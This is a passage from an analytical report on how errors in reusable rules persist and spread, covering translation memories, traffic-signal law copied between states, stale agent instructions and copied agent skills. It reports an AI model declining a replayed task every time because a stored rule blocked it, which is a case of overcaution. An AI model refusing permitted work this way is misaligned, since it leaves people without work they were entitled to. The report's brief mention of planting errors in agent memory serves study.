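A separate experiment supports part of this explanation. Carl and colleagues (2011), whose work Guerberof Arenas reviews, tracked the eyes of people who either translated English texts into Danish or corrected machine translations of them. The translators gave more attention to the English, while those correcting a draft gave more attention to the Danish. This is natural because translators have to read the English, whereas people correcting a draft can approve it without doing so, although they can't notice a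 missing "not" unless they compare the two texts.

If fluency makes errors hard to notice, the difference Guerberof found between human and machine suggestions is probably smaller now. She tested machine translation from the late 2000s, whose bad grammar made its errors easier to spot. Current language models write fluently in many languages, and their code can look just as tidy when it is wrong, like the secretary rule that Wiles accepted from GPT-4.

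Suggestions also discourage people from looking things up. Guerberof gave her translators a glossary of approved terms. They made two terminology errors in the text they wrote from scratch, but nine each with machine translation and the translation memory. They apparently consulted the glossary when they had to choose a word themselves, but tended to keep any plausible word that was already there.

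Bowker, whose students had a fixed 40 minutes, says time pressure makes all of this worse. But time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Ford set no time limit. Her participants took between 20 and 50 minutes over a text shorter than a page, and the students still let 40% of the false exact matches through, although some of them went back to check their work.

Low pay is a plausible reason that translators miss mistakes in exact matches. Clients often pay little or nothing for reviewing these matches. Everyone Ribas López surveyed thought translators should be paid for all matches, although two of the four professionals would have accepted less for exact ones. As a rough illustration, suppose that one exact match in 100 is wrong and a proper check takes 20 seconds. That would mean about 33 minutes of checking per mistake in the memory, or about 56 minutes per mistake caught if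 the translator caught 60% of them, and few people would do that unpaid. But neither Ford nor Guerberof varied the pay, so their experiments can't show how much more careful a paid reviewer would be.

It is also unclear whether experience helps translators notice errors. Guerberof Arenas also reviews a project at the software company Adobe in which new translators trusted machine translation more readily than senior ones did. In her own study, experienced translators did no better than the others with the translation memory, and they left slightly more errors in the machine-translated text. She suggests that they may have grown so used to machine translation's typical errors that they no longer noticed them.

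Translation memory is meant to save effort, so some of what looks like carelessness is translators using it as intended. In Sharon O'Brien's 2006 eye-tracking study of four translators, exact matches required the least mental effort and new sentences the most. But translators cannot tell a correct exact match from a false one without checking it.

### Does repeated review solve the problem?

A library entry may pass many readers in its lifetime, so a modest detection rate might seem good enough. Suppose that each reviewer independently catches a share *p* of the mistakes. The share that survives *n* reviews is

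(1 − p)ⁿ

With Ford's figure for the students, *p* is 0.6, and three reviews leave

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4% of the mistakes. A library that began with 1,000 faulty entries would have 400 after one review, 160 after two and 64 after three. With the professionals' figure of 40%, the same three reviews would leave 216. To get below ten, the library would need six reviews at the students' rate and ten at the professionals'.

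The formula assumes that every mistake is equally easy to catch, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that half the mistakes are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 30%. The average is still 60%, and the first review still leaves 400 of the 1,000 mistakes. But 350 of those 400 are hard, so the next reviewer catches far fewer than 60%. After three reviews, 172 mistakes remain instead of 64. Repeated review quickly removes the easy mistakes, so the ones left in the library are mostly hard to catch.

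Reviewers also influence one another. Ford's professionals worked in pairs, so two people had a chance to catch each false match. If they had checked independently, a joint rate of 40% would mean that each person alone caught only about 23%. More likely, they looked at the screen together and one relied on the other, so the pair worked more like one reviewer than two.

Something similar happens over time when an accepted entry returns with a mark of approval. A later reader has reason to think that somebody competent has already checked it, and may look less carefully or not at all. For illustration, suppose that the first reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, the next 30% and the last 15%. The share that survives is

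0.4 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.238

or almost four times the figure for independent reviews. If the later reviewers accept everything with a mark of approval, 40% of the mistakes remain however many people use the library. The approval record would meanwhile grow longer, and a newcomer could easily mistake three acceptances for three checks.

A translation memory can also raise the match score of a wrong translation. In the earlier example, "Cyclists may use this lane" retrieves the translation of "Cyclists may not use this lane" as an 83% match. If a translator overlooks the difference and accepts the translation unchanged, the tool saves it with the new English sentence. The next time "Cyclists may use this lane" appears, the tool offers the same wrong translation as a 100% match. Ford built her false exact matches by hand, but ordinary work can produce them this way.

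Her figures allow a rough estimate of how many mismatches would persist. The students left 47% of the fuzzy matches uncorrected. If each of these came back as a false exact match and the next student missed 40% of them, about 19% of the original mismatches would go uncorrected by both students. For the professionals, the figure would be about 14%. The calculation combines rates from different sentences and again assumes independence, so it is only an illustration. The same thing could happen in a specification library if a developer adapted a rule from another country, overlooked one difference, and stored the result as the approved rule for the new country.

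### From translators to engineers

None of these participants reviewed formal rules, so their detection rates can't be used to estimate precisely how often engineers would notice errors. Applying the translation research to another profession also means relying on thin evidence. Christensen and Schjoldager found only nine empirical academic studies of translation memories since 2000 that met their criteria, and they concluded that researchers still knew too little about how translators interact with the tools.

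Engineers may well do worse than Ford's participants, who could see the English and the translation together, in two languages they knew. A reviewer of a stored rule has to compare ordinary language with logic or code, and the legal text may be in another document. Comparing the two can even make a wrong rule look right. The AND formula for Rule 152 is wrong because the drafters presumably meant something else, but a reviewer who checks only for matching words would approve it, since the official wording also contains "and".

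On the other hand, an engineer who has to work through a formula symbol by symbol may read it more carefully than a translator reads a fluent paragraph. Engineers can also run a rule and see what it does, which nobody can do with a translation. How much these advantages help depends on whether people use them, though Wiles ran the secretary rule and still accepted it.

The translators' habit most likely to carry over to engineers is not checking the source. Guerberof's translators neglected the glossary when they already had a plausible term in front of them. An engineer who retrieves a rule with a condition called "manager" might likewise assume that it matches the statute's definition, and never look that definition up. Someone writing the rule from scratch would have to decide what the condition covered, and so would have a reason to read the definition.

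Existing work on formalisation does not show how much reuse adds to the problem, because Wiles and the teams in the bankruptcy study by Escher and colleagues missed mistakes in newly written rules, not in rules from a library. Bowker's design would suit an experiment that measures this. Three groups of engineers would formalise a set of norms, one from scratch, one with a sound library, and one with a library containing planted errors. The group without a library would matter most, because engineers who start from scratch also misread the law, and a faulty library reduces accuracy overall only if its users end up with more mistakes than they would have made without it.

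## When does a correct rule become wrong?

Ford's participants could have found every planted error by comparing the English with its translation. That comparison helps less with context loss and stale rules, because in those cases the entry starts out correct and becomes wrong only when it is copied elsewhere or when the law or the system changes.

### One heading, eleven translations

A translation memory loses context as soon as the tool cuts a document into segments, because it stores each segment without the surrounding text.

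Moorkens's *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora* examined four professional translation memories of software manuals, two English-to-German and two English-to-Japanese. In one of the Japanese memories, the English heading "Selecting" had eleven different translations. One meant simply "selection", and the other ten named the thing to select, such as polygons, assemblies or internal screw threads.

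Each "Selecting" heading presumably stood above instructions for a different object. English readers could tell which object from the page, but the translators seem to have thought it clearer to name it in Japanese. Every translation was probably right where it first appeared. But all eleven have the same English source in the translation memory, so a new "Selecting" heading matches all of them exactly, even though ten would be wrong on a page about arrows.

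Moorkens counted the extra translations as ten inconsistencies, because a translation memory is supposed to produce one translation for each repeated sentence. Across the four memories, between 4.3% and 6.3% of the entries with repeated English text differed from an earlier translation. Many of these were plain inconsistencies, such as a German manual that sometimes translated the name of a drawing pen and sometimes left it in English. But a maintainer who kept only one translation of "Selecting" would make correct headings wrong. The maintainer of a specification library could make the same mistake with two versions of a rule that contain different numbers, since one number may be an error or each may be right for its own state.

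Moorkens interviewed 13 people who worked with translation memories, and eight said that exact matches could be wrong. A chief operating officer said she warns customers that these are "not perfect matches all the time", but she tells her translators not to change them unless absolutely necessary. Whether she hears about a bad match then depends on how conscientious the translator is.

One translator in the study did try to preserve the context. The English text explained what to do after selecting "None (Color)", but the Japanese program had no such option and displayed one called "fill colour". The translator used the label on the screen and added a note explaining why. The tool stored the note as part of the translation, and the note spread to a second entry. The next person to accept that match could have printed the note in a manual. Some tools now compare neighbouring segments before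 they offer a match, but that wouldn't have helped here, because the text didn't show which option the Japanese program displayed.

### A California rule in Nevada

Rules can lose their context in the same way, as can the memories that AI agents store. California and Nevada share a border, and both require drivers to signal before turning. The California rule, in Justia's *CA Veh Code § 22108* (2023), is one sentence from 1959. Drivers must signal continuously for the last 100 feet before a turn, in town and country alike. A developer in Los Angeles might encode it as

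d ≥ 100

where d is the distance in feet over which the signal has been on without a break when the turn begins. This is a faithful formalisation of the sentence, and a careful reviewer would approve it.

The rule that Motional and Kontrol formalised, published by the Nevada Legislature (2024), requires 100 feet in Nevada's business and residential districts and 300 feet everywhere else. With D for "the road is in a business or residential district", the rule is

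(D → d ≥ 100) AND (NOT D → d ≥ 300)

Suppose a taxi company expands from Los Angeles to Las Vegas and copies over its California rule. The table compares that rule with Nevada law.

| Where the car turns | Signal on for | California copy | Nevada law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a district | 80 feet | Violation | Violation |
| In a district | 150 feet | Complies | Complies |
| Elsewhere | 80 feet | Violation | Violation |
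| Elsewhere | 150 feet | Complies | Violation |
| Elsewhere | 350 feet | Complies | Complies |

The copied rule is wrong only when a car outside a built-up district signals for at least 100 but less than 300 feet. But a car programmed to signal for at least 100 feet will probably signal for only slightly more than that, so it could break the law on almost every rural turn. The company could test signal distances in built-up districts a thousand times without seeing a failure. Its engineers would also have little reason to test rural roads separately, because the required distance is the same everywhere in California.

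The first failure might come sooner than the company expects. In Nevada, a residential district must have at least 300 feet of frontage occupied mainly by homes, so a road between a park and a golf course may count as "any other area" even in the middle of Las Vegas. At a steady 55 miles an hour, a car covers 100 feet in 1.2 seconds and 300 feet in 3.7, so the driver behind would get about two and a half seconds less warning. In practice, both times are longer because cars slow down before they turn.

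Copying in the other direction does less harm. A car that signals for 300 feet has also signalled for the last 100, so a taxi with Nevada's rule would comply with California's. But if the police used the Nevada rule to check recordings of California drivers, they would accuse people who had done nothing wrong. An overly strict rule is therefore safer for controlling a car than for checking whether a driver broke the law.

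Even in a car, Nevada's stricter 300-foot signal rule can conflict with the state's 200-foot limit on driving in a centre turn lane. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025) shows the same limit in California, but California's 100-foot signal fits within it. A developer who copied Nevada's signal rule to California would introduce a conflict that California's own law doesn't contain.

### What the formula leaves out

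The formula d ≥ 100 is incomplete even in California. Brown (2026), in *Failing to Signal*, a briefing from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's office, explains that drivers need to signal only if the turn may affect another vehicle. That condition is in the section before the 100-foot rule, and the courts read the two together. In a 2011 case, a driver turned right without signalling while a police officer approached from the opposite direction, about 55 feet away. The court found no violation, because the turn took the car away from the officer and there were no other vehicles. A program that applied only d ≥ 100 would have reported a violation.

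Nevada has a similar condition for other vehicles and also requires drivers to sound the horn if a turn may affect a pedestrian. The California copy lacks the horn requirement, so it is incomplete on city streets too, but tests of signal distance would not reveal the omission. Kontrol's team took a comparable risk by relying on other rules to fill the gaps.

Exceptions may also be in a different section from the rule. Another section of the same Nevada chapter exempts vehicles from most traffic rules while they are working on the road surface. A checker that had only the signal rule would flag a working road-marking truck that the law exempts.

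Definitions can still cause trouble after a developer notices the difference between the states. Suppose the taxi company adds the 300-foot requirement but keeps using its stored map of California's districts. Under Justia's *CA Veh Code § 515* (2025), a road can be in a residence district if it has at least 13 houses or business structures along one side within a quarter of a mile. FindLaw (2025) lists a further condition in a different section: a building counts only if its entrance faces the road and its front is within 75 feet of the roadway. Nevada measures frontage instead of counting buildings.

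A row of 13 small workshops could stand close to one side of the road, each 30 feet wide, with 70-foot gaps between them. The row would be 1,230 feet long, just under a quarter of a mile. Under California's definition, this would be a residence district, although nobody lives there. In Nevada, it would not be a residence district because it has no homes. It would not be a business district either. That requires at least 300 feet of business frontage within 600 feet of road, and the workshops fill only 180 of any 600 feet. Nevada law would therefore require a 300-foot signal, but the company's car, using California's definition, would signal for 100 feet.

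The two states' definitions of a business district are even easier to confuse, because both use the figures 300 and 600. In Nevada, any 600-foot stretch of road can qualify if businesses on both sides occupy 300 feet in total. In California, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), businesses on both sides must fill half the frontage along 300 feet of road. That is also 300 feet in total, but within 300 feet of road instead of 600.

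A rule may also depend on data that only some systems have. The Iowa Legislature's *Signal continuous* (2023) also requires 100 or 300 feet, but the distance depends on whether the speed limit is above 45 miles an hour. A car's map is more likely to include speed limits than the frontage of every building, so a developer might substitute Iowa's test for Nevada's. It would often give the right answer, since built-up streets tend to have low limits. But on a canyon road with a 35-mile-an-hour limit and no buildings, it would give 100 feet when Nevada requires 300.

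A bare number also omits the unit it assumes. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* recommends signalling at least 100 feet before a turn, but at least five seconds before changing lanes on a freeway. At 65 miles an hour, five seconds is about 477 feet, so a library that stored only "100" and "5" would make the longer signal look like the shorter one. If a car's software read the 100 as metres, it would signal for 328 feet, which happens to satisfy both of Nevada's distances. Nobody would then notice the missing rural requirement until somebody corrected the unit.

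### Can a rule be portable?

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, Boyd et al., 2019), a critique of attempts to build fairness into machine learning, describes a related problem called the portability trap. This is the failure to understand that a technical solution designed for one social setting may mislead or harm people in another. Programmers learn to value code that works in many settings, so they remove details that tie it to one setting. Selbst and colleagues argue that those details often determine what is fair. Even moving a risk-assessment tool from one court to another can be a mistake, because local concerns about fairness differ.

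The argument is conceptual, and it concerns systems that learn from data more than written rules. Written rules are easier to check against local conditions, because anyone can look up the 300 feet in Nevada's statute, whereas no official text lists a community's ideas of fairness. The argument also can't rule out all reuse, since d ≥ 100 works as well in San Diego as in Los Angeles. The difficulty is knowing which facts a rule depends on before it is copied.

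Hospitals have met this difficulty with Arden Syntax, a programming language for medical rules that became a standard in 1992. Each rule is a separate file that one hospital can give to another, which makes it a closer relative of a specification fragment than any translation is. The medical logic may be the same everywhere, but the patient data sit in local databases, each with its own names and structure. Authors therefore put the local query in curly braces. Simplified, a rule about blood sugar might begin

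glucose := read last {this hospital's query for blood glucose}

and refer only to "glucose" from then on. A hospital that receives the rule has to rewrite the part in braces to suit its own database. This is the curly braces problem, and it has long been an obstacle to sharing these rules.

The braces at least show which part is local. If a hospital forgets to replace the query, the rule will probably fail in a way that somebody notices. Assumptions outside the braces are more dangerous. Suppose a US hospital writes a rule that gives a warning when glucose is above 180, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A British hospital rewrites the query correctly, but its laboratory reports millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. A patient with a dangerous level of 450 mg/dL would have a reading of 25, and the rule would give no warning.

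So a notation that separates local data from general logic solves only part of the problem, because the author still has to recognise that the number 180 is local too. A developer in Los Angeles who has never driven in Nevada might not think of 100 feet as local either.

### When the law changes

A rule can go out of date even if it is never copied. The Nevada Legislature lists the years of amendment under each section of its laws, and some sections change much more often than others. The turn-signal section last changed in 1973, so an accurate formalisation from 1980 would still be accurate. The legislature amended the section on double penalties in work zones in seven different years between 2001 and 2021. Some of those changes may have been minor, but a maintainer who reviewed every rule once a decade would waste effort on the first section and miss changes to the second.

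An amendment can also extend a rule without changing the old part. On a Nevada road with one lane in each direction, drivers must leave at least 3 feet when they pass a bicycle. In 2019 the legislature defined "electric scooter" and extended the passing rule to scooter riders. A formalisation from 2018 would still be correct for bicycles and pass all its old tests, but it would probably omit scooter riders. Like the California signal rule in Nevada, it would fail only in cases its author had no reason to consider.

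Checking the rule's own section for amendments isn't always enough. The definition of an electric bicycle is in a different section, which the legislature amended in 2019 and 2021. Changing that definition can alter which riders the passing rule protects, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

### Six weeks of stale instructions

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) provides a detailed record of how instructions for AI agents go out of date. The paper covers a personal collection of files for job applications, language study and paperwork, which three AI agent tools edited every day under a shared AGENTS.md rule file. For six weeks from 4 September 2026, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded each repeatable mistake the agents made and its fix.

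The log contains 118 failures, and the largest group, 48 of them, was stale documentation. A typical example was a count of the available agent skills that nobody had updated after adding another skill. Most of these statements weren't norms, but agents relied on them much as they would on a stored rule. The total depends heavily on how hard anyone looked. Two full audits on 14 October accounted for 35 of the 48 cases, and without that day, stale documentation falls from 41% of failures to 16% (13 of 83).

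Automatic checks removed particular kinds of staleness, but each time a new kind appeared within one to nine days. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that had to change together, the next failures were outdated counts of skills and scripts. After a check for those counts was added, references turned up that still used the old names of renamed scripts.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also measured how many outdated statements an AI audit could find. The test used a copy of the files from just before a large clean-up, with 47 statements known to be out of date and 20 planted errors. Three Claude models audited the copy three times each. The best, Sonnet 5.5, found half of the 47 outdated statements on average, and at least 93% of its findings in every run were correct. This result may overstate what an AI audit can find, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47.

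Sonnet 5.5's three audit runs together found 30 of the 47 statements, or 64%. They would have found about 87% if each run had missed statements independently. As with repeated human review, some errors were much harder to find than others, and 12 of the 47 were missed in all nine runs by the three models.

Across the nine runs, the models found 30 of the 37 stale statements that conflicted with another current file, but only two of the five that could be identified solely from the history of changes. Five is a very small sample, but the difference matters for a library of formalised laws. When a legislature amends a statute, the stored rule, its tests and its notes still agree with one another, so an auditor must compare the rule with the current law to see that it is out of date.

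### Do newer models make old rules unnecessary?

A rule can also outlast the problem it was meant to solve. Over the six weeks, the written rules grew from 4,921 words to 15,122, even though Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cut them by about a third along the way. Adding a rule after a mistake was easy, but nothing indicated when a rule was no longer needed.

To look for such rules, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures. For each one, Sonnet 5.5 received the original task and the files as they were just before the fix. It tried the task three times without the fix and three times with it.

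Of the old failures, only the outdated skill counts recurred. They appeared in all three runs without the automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. In three other tasks, the old failure never occurred, with or without the fix. The last task gave no result because Sonnet 5.5 declined it every time. One stored rule required agents to stop before optional work if a deadline was close. The restored files contained old deadlines, but the computer's clock showed 19 October, so the deadlines looked imminent. The rule hadn't changed, but it blocked the experiment in the replay.

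The evidence supports treating at most one of these three fixes as no longer necessary. One task tested an automatic check for em-dashes in cover letters, but both versions kept the written ban on em-dashes. Another tested a guard against a command that could erase unsaved work, but no agent tried the command. Only one replay removed a written rule and then reached the situation the rule was for. That rule required agents to read the newest log entry before quoting a decision, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three runs without it.

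Three runs are a weak test, because a mistake that happens one time in three would be absent from all three about 30% of the time. The original failures also involved other models and tools, so a newer version of the same model may not explain the improvement. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi built the system, wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay, all within a single collection of files.

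The method is still easy to repeat, since the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test the rule again. This suits rules that correct a model's bad habits, but it needs care with legal requirements. Nevada's 300-foot requirement still applies if a newer driving system signals early without being told to. A successful replay might justify deleting a reminder from the system's instructions, but the company would still need the check that measures how long the signal was on.

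## How far do copies spread, and do corrections reach them?

Suppose someone notices the mistake in the AND version of Rule 152 and corrects the library's entry. The correction helps the taxi fleet in Glasgow and the delivery fleet in Leeds only if it reaches their cars, and that depends on how each fleet took the rule from the library.

### Copies and versioned references

Suppose Glasgow's developers pasted a copy of the formula into their own software, while the developers in Leeds wrote a line that makes their software fetch "Rule 152, version 1" from the library. The line in Leeds is a versioned reference, a link to a named version of a shared fragment, used instead of a separate copy.

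When the library publishes the OR formula as version 2, neither fleet changes at once. Leeds asked for version 1 and still gets it, but a simple program can compare that version with the newest one and alert the developers, who then only need to change the version number. No such program can help Glasgow, whose developers would have to hear about the correction some other way, remember where their formula came from, and find it in their code, perhaps under a different name. If Leeds had instead asked for the newest version, it would receive every correction and every new mistake immediately.

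Programmers have long used both methods. They usually include other people's code through a package manager, a tool that lists each borrowed component and its version, but they also copy files directly. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 cases of copying in a very large archive of open-source code. Only 4.3% had a record of where the file came from, and only 2.0% had a record of the version. These are low estimates, because the search covered only the messages and discussions attached to each change and part of the copied text. PointCloudLibrary, a package for processing 3D scans, contained code copied from the compression library zlib, and a security hole that zlib had fixed stayed open in the copy for nearly nine years. Tools that read lists of declared components could not flag the copy, because it was not listed.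 *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) found that such tools detect only 2.43% of reuse by copying.

References don't update themselves either. He et al. cite an earlier study in which 81.5% of software systems still used outdated components with known vulnerabilities, even though the systems had declared those components. A versioned reference makes it easy to find out that a correction exists, but somebody still has to apply it.

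### Tracing two million adoptions

The best evidence on how copied fragments spread between AI systems comes from agent skills. These are mostly task instructions, so the evidence shows what happens to copies but not how often formalised norms are wrong.

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. Of these files, 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another. Skills have no package manager, so developers reuse them by copying folders. The count leaves out private repositories, where companies probably keep many of their own rules.

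A count of this kind shows who has a skill but not who took it from whom. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) uses the change history of every SKILL.md file in the GitSkills data to investigate this. It leaves out forks, which are linked copies of whole repositories, and treats each distinct text as one skill. It counts an adoption each time a repository acquired a skill, and dates it to the first saved change that contained the file. No adoption can be dated before the repository was created, because a duplicated repository can bring older history with it. This method yielded 2,193,119 dated adoptions.

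Sources were harder to establish because copied skills rarely include a record of their origin. Seddik looked for changes that added ten or more skills at once and checked which earlier repositories had them. If a change added 20 skills and 16 of them already existed elsewhere, a repository that had at least eight of the 16 could count as the source. Seddik did not assign a source to skills added in smaller groups.

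Some installation tools record where and when they copied a skill, and Seddik used these records to check the method on 1,534 skill folders. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases. The recorded source had the skill earlier in 99.1% of cases, but Seddik's rule picked that source in only 26.7%. It usually picked a catalogue, a repository that collects other people's skills, because the catalogue had more of the same skills. The method is therefore reliable for dating a skill's arrival but much weaker for identifying its source. Seddik treats the inferred sources as distributors, not authors.

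Copying was uneven. Almost two thirds of repositories (64.2%) shared no skill with any other, and nearly all the copies came from a small number of repositories. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying. Developers copied whole collections far more often than single skills, so a faulty rule in a popular collection could reach many developers who never chose that rule and may not know they have it.

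### Do copies follow later changes?

Seddik tested whether copies change together by grouping the repositories that had exactly the same version of a skill in a given week. When a group changed, all its members moved to the same new version in only 11.1% of cases. The test is strict, since a change that reaches 99 of 100 copies still fails it, but it doesn't depend on guessing the source. The odds of a consistent change were 3.3 times as high for groups with a single owner, and groups spread over several owners almost never changed together.

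Seddik also found that 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. This figure depends on the inferred sources, so it would be weak evidence alone, but data from a study with a different method give nearly the same figure. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) matched 2,462 skills in ordinary software projects to their originals in skills.sh, a public registry. After adoption, 1,295 of the copies (53%) never changed, and 40.2% of these (about 521) missed at least one update to the original. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original changed, and 429 of those copies did not match the updated original. So the original changed in about 1,210 cases, and the copy matched the new version in 260 (21.5%).

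That calculation is rough because Gao and colleagues counted two texts as matching if they were at least 99% similar. A copy of a long skill could miss a correction that added a single "not" and still count as up to date, while a heavily customised copy could include the correction and count as different. For about 60% of the copies that never changed, the original hadn't changed either, so those copies weren't out of date.

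For comparison, Seddik cites the finding by He and colleagues that copied code files receive fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. The lower figure requires the exact repaired file to appear in the copying project, while the upper one requires only that the faulty file changed in some way. Both figures are much higher than the one for skills, but they are not directly comparable with it because He and colleagues looked only at fixes for known security holes, which people have strong reasons to adopt, whereas Seddik counted edits of every kind. Where He and colleagues could see both the original fix and the later repair, the median delay was 640 days. That is more than twice as long as skills had existed when Seddik's data ended, so copied code of the same age would also have missed most of its repairs.

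A copy that misses an edit isn't always worse off. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classified the changes to 5,628 frequently edited skills and found that 50.4% of the changes improved something that already worked. Even edits meant as corrections may not correct anything. The study ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 changes intended to improve security. With one scanner, the number of serious warnings fell in 15.2% of cases and rose in 12.5%. With the other, it fell in 10.8% and rose in 7.3%. Scanners can miss a real improvement, so these figures don't prove that most of the edits failed. But a library that sent every edit to every user would probably deliver some new faults along with the corrections.

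### What people change when they adapt a skill

Most people who copy a skill don't adapt it. Gao and colleagues traced 2,462 copies, of which 1,841 entered their new project almost word for word. They also compared a sample of 188 adapted copies with the originals. The table shows which parts people changed and, from a separate sample of 180 skills, the share of skills that contain each part.

| Part of the skill | Skills that contain it | Adapted copies that changed it |
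|---|---|---|
| When to use the skill | 100% | 38.8% |
| Links to references and resources | 72% | 34.6% |
| How to use tools and scripts | 76% | 30.3% |
| Setting up the environment | 25% | 16.0% |
| Handling failures | 50% | 5.9% |
| Dealing with the user | 63% | 1.6% |
| Monitoring work in progress | 23% | 0.5% |

People changed what would obviously fail in their own project. One developer replaced the name of a software component in an Android skill with the one the project used. Adapters also reformatted the text in almost half of the adapted copies. They hardly touched the instructions for dealing with users, although most skills have some. Some of these instructions, such as requirements to ask for permission before deleting a branch of code, are among the closest things in a skill to a norm. They may suit every project, but adapters would also have left them alone if they were wrong,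 because a missing request for permission, unlike a wrong path, doesn't produce an error message.

Some people who adapted copied fragments also removed the licences and authorship claims. This makes the copy tidier but removes the easiest way to trace the copy back to the original when a correction appears.

People who rewrite a skill's behaviour often change its constraints. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) analysed 1,126 adaptations in forks of six popular skill repositories. The most common change was to the skill's name, description or other metadata (18.2%), followed by new steps (17.8%) and new decision rules (15.1%). People added a strict requirement or prohibition in 14.6% of cases and weakened or removed a constraint in 9.2%. The sample contained only copies that somebody had changed, and 62% of them came from one repository,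 so the percentages don't show how often people alter constraints in general.

A difference between copies may be deliberate, as with the eleven translations of "Selecting", so an automatic update that restored a missing constraint would fix some copies and break others.

Wu and colleagues also report that 18.6% of the adaptations added security-sensitive content, such as references to passwords or commands that install software. These additions don't necessarily make skills more dangerous. When Seddik compared adapted skills with the exact version each person had copied, most of the added lines replaced others of the same kind.

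### Searching for the copies

If corrections don't reach the copies, a maintainer can try to find them. Exact duplicates are easy to find, because a program can compare a short fingerprint of each file. But among 137,470 skills from a much larger registry, Zhu and colleagues found that only 14.6% were exact duplicates, while 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill. Among skills with the same name, 97% of the similar pairs contained some modification, so a search for exact copies of a faulty rule would miss them. Asking authors to check their own work wouldn't be enough, since 95.3% of the similar pairs belonged to different authors.

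Searching for similar text finds more copies but also more false leads. Kim, Jiang and colleagues inspected 20 of the most similar pairs of skill repositories by hand and judged 15 to be real clones (*Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, 2026). Even a real clone may not contain the fault. Zhu and colleagues followed 16,587 links from 938 skills containing code associated with security weaknesses to similar skills, and only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same kind of code. A maintainer who assumed that every similar skill was faulty would usually be wrong, so someone has to check each one.

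Rule files are also copied between organisations, but the evidence for this is weaker. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public repositories and found that 10.1% of the configuration files were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. In 75.5% of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations, though that figure includes forks. About 80% of the files were ordinary scripts for testing and releasing software, so 10.1% isn't the duplication rate for instructions to AI agents.

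Madatha found that 58% of the 6,145 files written for agents had never changed since they were first saved, compared with 14% of ordinary scripts. Much of that gap is due to age, because the typical agent file was four months old and the typical script 17 months. Per month of existence, agent files changed about two thirds as often as scripts. Madatha also proposes a system for managing agent files, and so has an interest in showing that people neglect them.

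### Do risky skills spread further?

Seddik found that skills carrying a risk flag reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with the 41.1% expected if the same flags were assigned to skills at random. Developers may avoid such skills, or the skills may cluster in the same few collections, so that one repository receives several and many receive none. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that risky skills are more likely to be copied.

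Seddik flagged skills that include executable programs, approve the use of tools in advance or instruct an agent to take risky actions. These flags don't measure whether a skill is correct. A correct skill for releasing software would often be flagged because it has to run commands, while a skill that contained the AND version of Rule 152 in plain words would not. The result therefore can't show whether mistaken rules spread more or less than correct ones. Developers have no reason to avoid a mistaken rule that looks normal, so it might well spread as far as any other.

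Adapted copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. The net gain came from replacing one version of a skill with another from elsewhere, while the owners' own edits added and removed this ability about equally often. An update can therefore also bring in a capability that the user didn't ask for.

### Which repositories should reviewers check first?

Because so few repositories supply most of the copies, reviewers can prevent many adoptions of high-risk skills by first checking the repositories that others are most likely to copy from. Seddik trained a statistical model on copying before 1 April 2026 to predict which repositories these would be, based on each repository's number of skills, how often others had already copied from it, its age and its stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Seddik then calculated that removing every flagged skill from the 100 highest-scoring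 repositories would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, including copies made from other copies. Doing the same for the 100 repositories with the most stars would have prevented 0.5%.

The result held when Seddik moved the cut-off date a month earlier or later. Reviewers may not need the model, since a simple count of past copying identified four times as many later copies as stars did. They would also have some time to act, because new skills took weeks to reach most of their eventual adopters.

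The 14.9% figure is optimistic because it assumes that developers who couldn't get a flagged skill from a reviewed repository would not have found it elsewhere, and that reviewers recognise every skill they should remove. The second assumption is plausible when a program looks for executable files, but much less so when a person looks for misread laws. If reviewers caught only 60% of the faulty rules, as Ford's students did with false exact matches, the same audit would prevent about 9% of the later adoptions.

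An audit of this kind also doesn't help people who already have the faulty version. A library of formalised norms would need to keep reviewing its most copied collections and have some way to reach existing users, which versioned references could provide. Even if reviewers had known in advance which 100 repositories would matter most, they would have prevented only about a quarter of the later high-risk adoptions, because roughly half of all such adoptions involved skills that were new after the cut-off date.

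## Do AI agents repeat the mistakes in what they store?

Developers choose to copy a skill, but many AI agents also save and retrieve memories on their own, so a mistake can be stored and affect later tasks without any person reading it. Researchers can plant errors in these memories and compare results with and without the errors, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than counting copied files. But most of the memories they have tested hold records of simulated chores, database queries or driving manoeuvres, and few hold anything like a formalised norm.

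### The translator's loop without the translator

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's memory in almost the same terms as a translation memory. The agent's memory is a collection of pairs (q, e), where q is a past task and e is what the agent did. For a new task q′, the software retrieves the pairs whose q most resembles q′ and shows them to the model as examples. The model then produces e′, and the software may add (q′, e′) to the collection.

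| Step | Translator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
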